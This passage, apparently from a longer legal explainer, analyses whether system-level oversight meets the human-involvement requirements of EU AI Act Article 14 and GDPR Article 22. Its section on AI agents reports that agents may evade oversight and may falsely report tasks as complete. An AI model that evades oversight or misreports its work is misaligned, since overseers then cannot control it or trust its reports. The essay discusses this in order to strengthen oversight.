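# Can oversight of a whole system satisfy legal requirements for human involvement in automated decisions?

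## What does the law ask of humans, and what happens when decisions come too fast to review?

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make decisions that a person would otherwise make, such as who gets a loan or which job applicant gets an interview. European law requires human control over many of these systems, mainly through two provisions. Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, requires that people be able to oversee, override and stop a high-risk system. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts serious decisions about individuals made without meaningful human involvement. It is easy to picture how an official with forty files could meet these requirements, but much harder when the system makes decisions quickly.

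Suppose a system makes 1,000,000 decisions a day, or about twelve a second. A reviewer who reads the file, thinks about it and can change the outcome might need three minutes per decision. Reviewing every decision would then take 50,000 hours a day, or 6,250 people working eight-hour shifts without breaks. If the system runs seven days a week and each reviewer works five, the company needs about 8,750 people. Cutting the review to ten seconds reduces the daily number to about 350, but each reviewer then handles 2,880 decisions per shift and can do little more than click. At one minute per decision, which is little time to read a loan application, the company still needs more than 2,000 reviewers a day.

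The numbers are invented, but online platforms choose content for their users far more often than a million times a day. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) leave open that such a choice may be a "decision" under Article 22, notably where it can have serious consequences for the person. (The EDPB, or European Data Protection Board, brings together the EU's national privacy regulators; the DSA is the EU's law on online platforms.) The wording is cautious, and most feeds probably fall outside Article 22. But if even a small share falls under it, nobody will read those decisions one at a time.

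At that speed, a company can still offer system-level oversight, in which people control how the system behaves as a whole through monitoring, limits, audits and the power to stop it, without looking at each decision. The alternative is individual review, in which a person examines one particular decision and has the power to change it. Whether system-level oversight is enough depends on which of the two laws applies, and they differ in almost every relevant respect.

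### The two laws

Fazlioglu (2026), in *EU AI Act*, describes the AI Act as primarily a product-safety law with a concern for individual rights built in. It binds providers, who develop an AI system and put it on the market or into service, and deployers, who use a system under their own authority. Article 14 applies to high-risk systems. A system can qualify as high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III, or because it is a product that EU product law already regulates, or a safety component of one (Annex I). The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives examples such as credit scoring that can prevent someone from getting a loan, software that sorts CVs, the scoring of exams, and AI in robot-assisted surgery. A tool that only makes recommendations to a human decision-maker can also be high-risk.

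To protect health, safety and fundamental rights, Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* lets the provider build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. How much oversight is enough depends on the risks, the system's autonomy and the context of use.

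The GDPR instead places its duties on the controller, meaning whoever decides why and how to process personal data. It protects the individuals whose data is processed, as a matter of fundamental rights. Article 22 applies when a controller makes a decision about a person that has legal or similarly serious effects and is based solely on automated processing of personal data. "Solely" means without meaningful human involvement. The GDPR also applies regardless of the technology used, as Levitina (2024) notes when comparing it with the AI Act in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*. For example, a script that refuses benefit claims by a fixed rule may be too simple to count as AI under the AI Act but still fall under Article 22.

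Article 22 is worded as an individual right, but Levitina explains that in practice it works as a general prohibition with three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law authorises it. A controller that relies on the contract or consent exception must provide safeguards, including the chance to obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the result. Where a law authorises the decision, that law must provide suitable protections. The controller can therefore either involve a person before the decision is made, or fit the process into an exception and, typically, have a person available afterwards for those who ask.

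The most important difference for fast systems is that Article 14 concerns the system as a whole, while Article 22 concerns each decision. One well-designed oversight arrangement can in principle cover a million outputs under Article 14, but under Article 22 whether a person took part must be determined separately for each applicant.

Both laws can apply to the same software. An employer might buy a CV-sorting tool and let it send out the rejections. Under the AI Act, the firm that built the tool is the provider and the employer is the deployer. The employer is also the controller under the GDPR, because it decided to process the applicants' data for this purpose. The tool is on the AI Act's high-risk list, and losing a job opportunity is plausibly serious enough to make each rejection a significant decision under the GDPR. In other cases only one law applies. An AI safety component in a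 gas network may be high-risk without processing any personal data. On the EDPB's cautious view, a social media feed may produce Article 22 decisions without being a listed high-risk use.

Where the AI Act and the GDPR both apply, complying with one is no defence under the other. Article 2(7) of the AI Act, in the amended version on EUR-Lex, provides that the Act does not affect the GDPR. The only two exceptions cover using sensitive data to detect bias and data in regulatory test environments, and neither concerns human involvement. An employer with an excellent monitoring team and a working stop button therefore still has to explain who, if anyone, took part in rejecting a given applicant. Conversely, having a recruiter sign off every rejection may take the employer outside Article 22 of the GDPR, but this does not show that anybody is watching the tool for faults that appear only across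 thousands of cases.

The Commission and the EDPB have been preparing joint guidelines on how the two regimes fit together, but progress has been slow. In June 2026, a first draft was still expected and a final version was possible by the end of the year, according to *A view from Brussels*, a column from the IAPP, the privacy profession's main association.

### In the loop and on the loop

People who discuss these duties usually talk loosely about a human "in the loop" or "on the loop". The same phrase can describe an annotator who labels training data and a manager who could, in theory, override a hiring recommendation. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) propose replacing the loop metaphor with a causal question about whether the process would produce a decision if the human did nothing.

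A human is in the loop if the process would not produce a result without their contribution. Baum and Laux call this person a gate, because the process stops and waits for them. A human is on the loop if the process would finish without them, but they can prevent, change or override the result, or alter the process itself. This person is a switch, because they make a difference only by stepping in.

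Some arrangements that look alike fall on opposite sides of this line. Baum and Laux take an example from an older, influential scale of automation levels. At one level, the computer carries out its suggestion only if a person approves. At the next, it carries out the suggestion unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. These levels are adjacent on the scale, but the person plays a different causal role in each. If the person falls asleep, the first system carries out none of its suggestions and the second carries out all of them. A compulsory sign-off is therefore a gate even when it has become routine, while a supervisor who watches attentively and lets every decision pass is still a switch.

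This is why higher volume is a much bigger problem for a gate than for a switch. A person has to approve every decision at a gate, so the work grows in proportion to the number of decisions, which is where the figure of 6,250 reviewers came from. A switch requires someone to step in only when something goes wrong. Doubling the number of decisions may then require better monitoring tools, but not necessarily twice as many people.

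On-the-loop control also varies in its timing, and Baum and Laux separate three forms:

- Live control ("synchronous" in their terms): a person monitors the system as it runs and can step in at once. Their example is a safety operator who watches a fleet of warehouse robots on a dashboard, with overall metrics and camera feeds, while the robots find their own way around.
- Periodic control ("asynchronous"): a person goes through daily logs or carries out a weekly audit, and then adjusts the system's parameters or has it retrained. The decisions in the log have already taken effect, so the correction reaches only later ones.
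- Control set in advance ("anticipatory"): a person fixes the limits within which the system may act. A car's emergency braking is too quick for anyone to correct in the moment, but a person can set beforehand how sensitive it is or at what distance it triggers.

Under live control, unlike periodic control, a reviewer can still change a decision before it takes effect, even if the review takes time. Baum and Laux therefore treat it as live control with a delay when a bank holds a day's decisions in a batch and releases them only after someone has gone through them. Design choices count as control set in advance only if they set limits for a system in actual use in a particular setting, and someone can look at how the system behaves and revise those limits.

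Of the three forms, only live control can change a particular decision before it reaches the person concerned, and at twelve decisions a second it will do so for only a tiny fraction of them. The operator might notice that refusals have doubled since noon and halt the system, which is valuable, but will not notice that the refusal at 12:04:31 was based on somebody else's debts. Periodic control and limits set in advance shape the process without intervening in individual cases. Baum and Laux suggest that for fast and opaque systems, control set in advance may remain workable when the reactive forms no longer are. Their claim is about feasibility and does not establish that such control satisfies a legal duty.

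Baum and Laux read Article 22 of the GDPR as naturally requiring a human in the loop, and Article 14 of the AI Act as requiring a human on the loop. They add that merely having someone stand by with access to an off switch doesn't satisfy Article 14. In their view, the overseer must be systematically prepared to monitor the system consciously and able to intervene in ways that substantially reduce its risks.

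This scholarly proposal is useful but has limits. Baum and Laux say they are not trying to interpret the AI Act's own terms, and their proposal binds no court. It also fits the Article 22 exceptions less neatly, since a controller that relies on one needs no gate before the decision. Baum and Laux are also arguably too hard on Article 22. They read it as requiring only that a human was present, so that a perfunctory gate would pass. But the EU privacy regulators' guidelines, as Levitina summarises them, call for a person with the authority and competence to change the decision, and warn controllers against token involvement.

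The 350 people have ten seconds per decision, and nothing goes out until they click. Even so, their review may well not count legally as meaningful human involvement. They are not overseers either, unless someone has also trained and equipped them to spot faults in the system. A company could therefore employ all 350 and still fall short under both laws.

### What applies now

The GDPR has applied since May 2018, and Article 22 binds controllers today. The Commission has proposed changes to Article 22 in a wider package called the Digital Omnibus, which is still under negotiation and not yet law. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by a network of European digital rights groups, reported in March that an early compromise text in the Council, where the member states' governments sit, appeared to have dropped those changes. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced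 on 21 October that the governments had agreed their negotiating position on the package.

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, including Article 14, do not apply yet. The Act entered into force in August 2024 but applies in stages, and the duties for the listed high-risk uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, the general date of application. A separate amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. Fazlioglu's *Rewriting the rules of AI* dates the political agreement to 7 May 2026 and the amendment's entry into force to 27 July, six days before the deadline. Under the amended Article 113 on EUR-Lex, the high-risk duties apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for the regulated products in Annex I. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. Lawmakers said they postponed the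 duties because technical standards and guidance were late, member states had been slow to set up the responsible authorities, and keeping the old date would have raised compliance costs too much.

Some systems will stay outside Article 14 even then. The amended Act covers a high-risk system placed on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A provider that first sells a CV-sorting tool in November 2027 and leaves the design unchanged can keep selling copies of it without meeting the new requirements. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities, however, have until 2 August 2030 to comply. The amendment also removes AI in machinery from the direct scope of Article 14 and requires the Commission to add corresponding requirements to the machinery rules. For other regulated products, the Commission may limit duties such as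 human oversight where existing product law protects people at least as well.

Nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet, so no court has had reason to apply it. Smith (2026), in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, identified two references to the EU Court of Justice as the first to invoke the Act's substantive provisions. Both concern Article 86, on the right to an explanation of certain decisions. One reference comes from a Sofia court hearing a dispute over a mobile phone company's automatically generated bills. Its 17 questions, listed in EUR-Lex's *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025), include whether a judge may review an automated decision and whether lawyers "with high moral and ethical standards" must be involved in running such a system. None concerns Article 14, so for now the article's meaning has to come mostly from its wording.

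## Does Article 14 of the AI Act require a person to check each decision?

Article 14 probably doesn't require a person to check each decision for most high-risk systems. It requires that people be able to intervene. Only its last paragraph, on identifying people at a distance from their biometric data, bars the deployer from acting on a result until humans have confirmed it. However, the abilities listed in the article include overriding an output "in any particular situation", which an overseer can hardly do without seeing particular outputs. Some commentators conclude that a person may have to review a decision before it takes effect if nobody can undo it afterwards.

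### What the wording requires

The 2026 amendment postponed Article 14 but did not change its wording, as the European Commission's consolidated text shows. Paragraph 1 requires providers to design the system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. So even thorough testing before launch does not meet this duty.

Under paragraph 2, human oversight must aim to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in normal use and in any misuse the provider could reasonably foresee. The paragraph gives particular weight to risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems.

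*Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) notes that legal scholars, including Enqvist (2023), often treat human oversight as a way to preserve human autonomy, whereas Article 14 mentions only reducing risk. If autonomy were the aim, a rejected applicant could argue that a human should have made the decision, however accurate the software was. But if the aim is to reduce risk, a control can count even when nobody reviews that applicant's file, provided it makes wrongful rejections less likely.

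Article 14(3) requires oversight measures to be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. A tool that suggests exam marks to a teacher would presumably need less oversight than one that fails candidates on its own.

Paragraph 4 turns to the people who do the overseeing. The provider must supply the system in such a way that they are "enabled, as appropriate and proportionate" to do the following:

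- (a) understand the system's capacities and limits and monitor its operation, so that they can detect and deal with anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance;
- (b) stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
- (c) interpret the output correctly, for example with the help of interpretation tools;
- (d) decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
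- (e) intervene in the system's operation, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Items (a) to (c) concern what the overseer knows, and the other two concern what the overseer can do. An overseer can satisfy (e) by acting on the system as a whole. Most of the disagreement is about (d), which concerns a single output.

The Act's recitals, the numbered explanations that precede the articles, are not binding but help courts interpret the articles. Krzysztof Wojdyło, a lawyer at the Polish firm Wardyński & Partners, discusses recital 73 in In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems*. Under the recital, a high-risk system should, where appropriate, respond to human intervention and have built-in limits that it cannot override. It should also, where appropriate, give overseers the information they need to decide whether, when and how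 to intervene. This describes someone who intervenes selectively, since a person who had to approve every output would not need to decide when to intervene.

### What the deployer has to do

Article 14 binds the provider. In principle, a deployer could receive a system that is easy to oversee and assign nobody to oversee it. Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions for use and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The German electrical engineering association VDE lists further tasks for the deployer under the same article: carrying out the oversight measures, making sure that input data is relevant and sufficiently representative, and suspending use if risks or malfunctions arise.

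The Act never explicitly requires deployers to oversee the system, which Wojdyło calls an essential defect. Read literally, Article 26(2) specifies only who should oversee the system if anyone does, so a deployer might argue that oversight is optional.

Wojdyło rejects that reading for good reasons. Article 13(3)(d) requires the provider's instructions to describe the oversight measures, so a deployer who has to follow the instructions has to apply those measures. Article 27 also requires certain deployers to describe how they implement oversight when they assess a system's impact on fundamental rights, which would be a strange requirement if oversight were optional.

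One remaining weakness is that the deployer's duty, if it comes largely through the instructions, depends on what the provider wrote. The maker of a credit-scoring tool might instruct lenders to have a person read every refusal within five points of the cut-off. Another maker might tell them only to monitor refusal rates. Lenders using the two tools would then have very different daily obligations under the same article.

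The Act also sets no ratio of overseers to decisions, so one overseer for a million decisions a day is not unlawful in itself. The provider and deployer would have to show that this person's oversight is effective, which may be difficult. Corrêa and colleagues criticise the lack of provisions on how organisations should arrange oversight and how long it should last. A detailed checklist would not easily fill this gap. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that the possible items are endless, from the skills an overseer needs to the longest time anyone should spend on the task, and that a company could tick them all without reducing the risks much.

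### The argument that system-level oversight is enough

The word "enabled" in paragraph 4 is the strongest textual evidence that Article 14 does not require a person to check each decision. Overseers must be able to override an output, but this does not mean they must review every one, just as a shop manager who can refund any purchase does not have to inspect every receipt. The phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" loosens the requirement further, since it applies to all five abilities listed in the paragraph.

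Paragraph 5 sets a case-by-case rule for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example by matching faces on a station's cameras against a database. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The two-person rule does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

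Even this rule applies only when the deployer wants to act on a match. Suppose the cameras compare 50,000 faces in a day and report thirty matches, and staff want to act on ten of them. Two people must then each verify those ten, but nobody has to look at the other 49,990 comparisons.

Paragraph 5 of Article 14 requires a human check of particular results for one type of system, which suggests that other systems need no such check. Paragraph 5 might be special only in requiring *two* people, with a check by one person still the ordinary rule. But its requirement applies "in addition", and paragraph 4 contains no one-person check for it to add to. Wojdyło also reads paragraph 5 as the only place in Article 14 that expressly puts a human in the loop, and finds a similar effect in Article 5(1)(d), which restricts software that predicts whether someone will commit a crime.

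Item (b) offers some further support because it mentions automation bias "in particular" for systems that supply information or recommendations for decisions that people take. The phrase would be unnecessary if a person took the final decision in every high-risk system.

Baum and Laux reach the same conclusion because, under their definition, an overseer can intervene without being involved in every decision. Their definition cannot prove what Article 14 requires, but it fits the article's verbs, which are about monitoring and intervening.

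Compulsory sign-offs also carry a practical risk. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports Fink's warning that the human overseer may become a "liability sponge", who absorbs the blame for failures they could not realistically prevent. A reviewer with ten seconds per case would be in that position.

### The argument that overseers need to see particular outputs

Item (d) must require more than the power to stop the whole system, or it would have no purpose, since anyone who can halt a system can prevent its next output. The most likely addition is the ability to change one result while the system keeps running. To do that, the overseer needs some way to find the result, understand it and change it.

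The aim in paragraph 2 also supports this reading, because the fundamental rights that oversight must protect belong to individuals. Corrêa and colleagues argue that the oversight requirement is partly meant to counter discrimination. They also describe a hope in the literature that humans will bring empathy and attention to personal circumstances. In their example, a teacher talks to a student who keeps failing and learns that the student has an undiagnosed condition or looks after siblings at home. A chart of average marks is unlikely to show such facts.

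However, a duty to minimise risks to people's rights is weaker than a guarantee that someone will consider each person's circumstances. Corrêa and colleagues themselves conclude that the Act only partly supports the hopes they describe. The argument from rights shows that an overseer cannot ignore individuals altogether, but not that the overseer must read every file.

An overseer can review a selection of outputs, identified through automatic alerts, random samples or complaints, instead of reading all of them. Wojdyło accepts that overseers may use other software, as long as it supports human awareness of what the system is doing and does not replace that awareness. The rules for selecting cases are then very important. An alert that fires only when the system reports low confidence will miss cases in which the system is wrong but reports high confidence, and the overseer may never learn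 of them.

On the most plausible reading, Article 14 requires that an overseer be able to intervene in any decision, but not that someone review every decision. The overseer also needs a realistic chance of identifying the decisions that need attention.

### A pay system monitored through averages

Wojdyło gives an example that tests this reading. An AI system decides employees' pay rises, and the people in charge check only whether the overall results stay within a set level of parity, without examining individual rises. Wojdyło treats this as "human in command", a category from the 2019 ethics guidelines of the Commission's expert group on AI that describes high-level control over a system and over whether to use it.

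If the company has 500 women and 500 men, and the average rise is 3% for both groups, the parity figure is perfect. But the system may have given one woman nothing because it counted her parental leave as absence, and given another 6% for no good reason, and these two errors cancel out in the average.

Corrêa and colleagues distinguish group fairness, which means that different groups receive proportionally similar outcomes, from individual fairness, which means that people with the same attributes receive similar predictions. The parity figure measures only group fairness, but it can reveal patterns that someone reviewing one file at a time would probably miss, such as women's rises being half a point lower across the whole company.

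The arrangement meets part of item (a) of paragraph 4 reasonably well, because it can detect one important kind of anomaly. It may also satisfy item (e), since a manager who sees the parity figure drop can suspend the next round of rises. Wojdyło considers ongoing monitoring safer, but does not rule out that high-level control is enough if (e) is meant to correct the system for the future.

The arrangement falls short on item (d). An overseer who sees only two averages does not know about the rise of 0%, so they cannot override it. Item (c) is also a problem, because the overseer cannot interpret an output they never see.

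An employer can correct a pay rise afterwards, with back pay if necessary. For reversible outputs like this, Wojdyło would allow later review of only selected results, such as those that employees challenge. Wojdyło also recommends periodically checking a sample, whether or not anyone has complained. If 2% of the 1,000 employees object and the company samples another thirty rises, someone has to read about fifty files. To correct errors, that person also needs access to the records and the authority to change the amount.

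### Decisions that cannot be undone

Pay decisions can be reviewed after the fact because money can be repaid. Wojdyło contrasts them with a system that monitors several thousand students during an exam and removes those it catches misbehaving. Correcting a mistaken removal the next day is too late because the student has already lost the chance to sit the exam.

Article 14(4)(d) can be read in two ways for high-risk systems whose outputs cannot be reversed. If the ability to "disregard, override or reverse the output" is a separate requirement, it effectively bans these systems. The ban would cover many systems in critical infrastructure and medical devices, and Wojdyło doubts that this reading is correct. On the other reading, an overseer may either reverse an output or decide beforehand not to use the system in that situation, so only the second option is available when an output cannot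 be reversed.

Wojdyło concludes from this that, for irreversible outputs, the overseer must know about each case before the effects occur and have enough time to examine it. In the exam, someone would have to look at every proposed removal, and high-level control or spot checks would not be enough.

Wojdyło classes this arrangement as on-the-loop oversight. Under Baum and Laux's causal test, that label is correct only if each removal goes ahead unless the supervisor objects. If the supervisor must confirm each removal first, the supervisor is in the loop.

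Nannini and colleagues agree that retrospective review can be insufficient for irreversible actions, but only if the provider's risk assessment finds that irreversibility leaves an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. In that case, people must be able to intervene in real time, for instance through a confirmation prompt before a high-impact action. Where the remaining risk is acceptable, they argue, Article 14 does not require approval beforehand, even for irreversible actions.

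The conditional version fits the text better. Paragraph 3 ties the measures to risk, and paragraph 4 makes every ability subject to proportionality, so irreversibility alone should not decide whether a person must review an action in advance. The conditional version also handles emergencies better. When a safety system closes a gas valve, the effect may be irreversible, but waiting for a person could be far more dangerous. Nannini and colleagues want providers to document the consequences of not acting as well, including how urgent the action is. Wojdyło concedes that advance review may be very difficult in critical infrastructure.

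But the conditional version gives a lot of power to the provider, who makes the risk assessment and has a commercial interest in the answer. Wojdyło warns that the word "appropriate" should not become an excuse for dropping an oversight measure because it does not suit the system's architecture. Wojdyło has in mind systems that gain efficiency by running huge numbers of processes in a short time, and thinks some of them may have to slow down. A provider who designs a system to make twelve decisions a second cannot reasonably cite that speed as the reason no human can intervene.

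How much advance review slows a system depends on how many decisions are both irreversible and serious. If the system that makes a million decisions a day needs advance review for 1,000 of them, at three minutes each, the work takes fifty hours, or seven people on eight-hour shifts. If 100,000 need review, the company needs 625 people. In the exam example the number is probably small, because the supervisor reviews only proposed removals, not every movement the cameras record.

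### AI agents

AI agents make these questions harder because they carry out many steps in a row. Nannini and colleagues describe them as systems that plan, use external tools and carry out multi-step tasks with reduced human involvement. Article 14 applies to an agent only if it is a high-risk system. An agent that screens CVs, ranks candidates and drafts rejection emails is high-risk, while one that only summarises documents for a research team usually is not.

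Item (d) refers to "the output" of a system, which is easy to identify when software produces a credit score. It is harder to identify when a recruitment agent searches a database, discards some applications, ranks the rest, books interviews and sends emails. An overseer who sees only the final shortlist would miss the step at which the agent discarded a good candidate. A draft ISO guide to human oversight has the same problem. Nannini and colleagues find that it assumes a bounded system that presents separate outputs to a human reviewer, which does not match a group of agents that pass work to each other.

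One proposal is to set the level of oversight for each action, based on the type of action and what is happening at the time. Some actions would need only a later audit, others live monitoring, and the riskiest would need approval in advance. For example, if an agent calls a credit-scoring model and the result falls close to the decision threshold, the case should go to a person because an error is more likely there.

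To prevent long queues, the agent would pause only the steps that depend on the action awaiting approval and continue with the rest. A recruitment agent could keep scheduling interviews for other posts while a manager decides whether to approve one rejection. Nannini and colleagues think Article 14 requires this graduated control, but they say no existing infrastructure fully provides it.

An agent may also work around its oversight. Nannini and colleagues point to training data full of examples of people and organisations evading oversight, and to reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, which may reward evasion. Telling the agent not to bypass the overseer is therefore not enough, so they want limits outside the model, such as an email connection that lets the agent read messages but not send or delete them. They also cite tests in which agents reported a task as complete when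 it was not. An overseer who relies on the agent's own reports could therefore approve every step and still miss the failure.

Oversight of the whole system also requires detecting changes in an agent's behaviour, which can drift as the agent accumulates memory or finds new ways to combine its tools. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot meet the Act's requirements if the provider cannot detect when it has moved outside the behaviour originally assessed. Adding reviewers at the end of the process would not solve that problem.

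### Standards and guidelines at the end of 2026

Providers will look for practical answers in harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, explains that a system conforming to a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the Act's corresponding requirements once the EU's Official Journal has published the standard's reference. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, but the standards bodies missed the original deadline of April 2025 and an extended one in August 2025. They published a standard on quality management in October 2026, when the rest were still in development.

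The standard on human oversight is among those still unfinished. DIN, the German standards institute, published a draft, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. The draft is Part 3 of a series on trustworthy AI, but older guides refer to Part 1, where the drafters had originally placed human oversight. According to *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, a page from the British standards body BSI, the document is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service.

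DIN sells the draft, but its public table of contents indicates its approach. The draft has three categories of oversight measure: retrospective review, intervention triggered by an alert, and continuous monitoring. Other clauses cover the time available to react, overloaded overseers, testing for automation bias, and cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. Disregarding, overriding and reversing an output each have their own clause, as does bringing the system to a safe state. For remote biometric identification, the draft covers technical measures to block unreviewed results.

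This structure supports the view that Article 14 does not require a person to check every decision. A standard that required review of every decision in advance would hardly need a category for retrospective review or for alerts. But the separate clauses on disregarding, overriding and reversing outputs suggest that the drafters do not consider a stop button sufficient. Much will depend on the conditions for each measure, especially on when a provider may treat live intervention as infeasible, and the drafters can still change these conditions.

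On 27 November 2026, the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more openness about how the standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

The Commission has also yet to publish guidelines on Article 14. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, from the Cypriot organisation EOC, lists planned guidelines on the high-risk requirements and on the obligations of providers and deployers, both due in 2026. Neither appears to have come out by early December. Spain's AI agency, AESIA, has issued a non-binding guide to human oversight to help companies until the standards are ready.

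According to a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) state that human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk, because it does not change the system's purpose or area of use. A lender therefore cannot avoid Article 14 by having a person approve each loan. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

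## When is a decision solely automated under Article 22 of the GDPR?

A lender may avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having a person approve each loan, if that person's involvement is meaningful, but it would still be subject to Article 14 of the AI Act. The guidelines and cases so far suggest that the person must take part in the individual decision, and that supervising the whole system is not enough. However, no controller in the leading cases argued that such supervision was enough.

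### The three conditions

The leading judgment is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers usually call SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. The EU Court of Justice (CJEU) held that Article 22(1) applies only if there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects on the person.

The GDPR does not define "decision", but the Court read the word broadly, relying on recital 71. The recital gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example and says a decision "may include a measure". A decision therefore does not require a formal ruling or a letter, and a number that a computer calculates about someone can count as one if enough depends on it.

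The main guidance on which effects count is the *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017, revised February 2018) from the Article 29 Working Party, the EDPB's predecessor. Under the guidelines, cancelling a contract or refusing a housing benefit has legal effects. Refusing someone credit or a job can have a similarly significant effect, because it can seriously change their circumstances or exclude them from something important. Most targeted advertising does not reach that level.

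"Solely" is the hardest word in Article 22 to interpret. Regulators reject a literal reading, under which a controller would escape the article if a clerk merely pressed "send" on a refusal written by software. It is less clear how much the clerk must do, and there is little older case law on the question. FPF (2022), a survey by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, notes that authorities scarcely enforced the equivalent rule before the GDPR.

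### A prohibition, not only a right to object

Treating Article 22(1) as a prohibition was controversial at first, because the word "right" suggests that a company may automate its decisions until someone objects. When the Working Party published its draft guidelines in 2017, the IAPP's *Why we're concerned about the WP29's guidelines on machine learning* criticized them for turning a simple right to opt out into a full prohibition. Under the draft, as quoted in the IAPP's *Did the WP29 misinterpret the GDPR on automated decision making*, people do not have to object, and the controller may proceed only under one of the three exceptions.

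The choice between these readings greatly affects how much human review a high-volume system needs. Suppose a lender's software refuses 40,000 applications a day and one applicant in 200 objects. If Article 22 were only a right to object, the lender would have to review 200 refusals a day, which would take ten hours at three minutes each. If it is a prohibition, the lender needs either an exception or a person involved in all 40,000 refusals. Reviewing them all at the same pace would take 2,000 hours a day, or 250 people working eight-hour shifts.

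The CJEU settled the dispute in SCHUFA, holding that Article 22(1) is a prohibition in principle and applies whether or not the person concerned invokes it. The Court pointed to Article 22(2), which lists the only cases in which the GDPR permits decisions covered by Article 22(1). One of these is explicit consent, which a controller would hardly need if it could make such decisions until people objected.

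### The regulators' test

According to the Working Party, a controller cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. If an employee routinely applies the software's results to people but has no real influence on the outcome, the decisions are still solely automated. For the involvement to be more than a token gesture, the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

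Suppose a loan officer receives an application with a credit score of 540, and the software recommends refusing anything below 600. The officer lacks authority if only head office can approve such a loan and head office never does. The officer lacks competence if nobody has explained what goes into the score or when it tends to be wrong. If the screen shows only the score, even a senior and careful officer has nothing to weigh against it. With the full file, the officer might notice that the score reflects a debt the applicant has since repaid, and approve the loan. The software's output would then be a recommendation, and the decision would not be solely automated.

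Levitina explains that reviewers should consider several sources of information so that they do not rely too heavily on the automated result. Levitina also reports that Spain's data protection authority considers reviewers' qualifications and diligence. Under that approach, a reviewer with full formal authority who never examines a file would not be enough.

The guidelines set no minimum time per case and no minimum share of decisions that reviewers must change. This is sensible, because a reviewer who agrees with the software 99% of the time may be careless, or the software may be very accurate. But it also means a controller cannot prove meaningful involvement with a single number. The Working Party expects controllers to record in their impact assessments how far people are involved and at what stage.

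### When the score is already the decision

The SCHUFA case began when a lender refused a loan to a woman, known as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from the credit agency. OQ asked the agency to give her the data it held on her and to erase some entries she considered wrong. The agency disclosed her score and outlined how it calculated scores, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It also said that the lenders made the actual decisions.

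The CJEU concluded that producing a credit score is itself a decision about a person when the score plays a determining role in whether that person gets credit. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refuse the loan when the score is too low. If the lender's refusal had been the only decision, Article 22 would not have covered the agency that produced the score.

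The Court was worried that if the score counted only as a preparatory step, there would be a gap in protection. Credit agencies could escape Article 22 even though their scores largely determined who got a loan. Applicants would also struggle to find out how the agency calculated their scores, because the agency would not owe them the explanation that the GDPR requires for automated decisions, and the bank generally would not have the information.

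This weakens the claim that a person who reviews cases after scoring makes the decision. Suppose a bank employee opens the files of 1,000 applicants with low scores and refuses 985 of them. If the score determined nearly all of these outcomes, it is itself the decision, and software alone produced it. The employee's later review doesn't change that, even if they sincerely believe they are deciding each case. If the employee instead weighed income and savings that the score left out, and approved 400 of the 1,000, it would be much harder to argue that the score was decisive.

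The judgment does not set a percentage at which a score becomes decisive. As Verfassungsblog (2023) notes, the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about how lenders used it. The same score could therefore fall outside Article 22 if lenders gave it less weight. The Court also did not have to say what meaningful involvement looks like, because everyone accepted that the agency's scoring was automated profiling.

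Part of the Court's reasoning depended on three parties being involved, with the agency holding the information and the bank refusing the loan, so it was less clear what would happen if one organisation both calculated the score and made the final decision. Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, dealt with such a case two weeks later in *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023).

Austria's public employment service, the AMS, developed an algorithm that sorted job seekers into categories to assist its counsellors. According to a ministry's answer to the Austrian Parliament, the data protection authority banned the algorithm in August 2020 for lack of a legal basis. A lower court lifted the ban that December, and the authority appealed.

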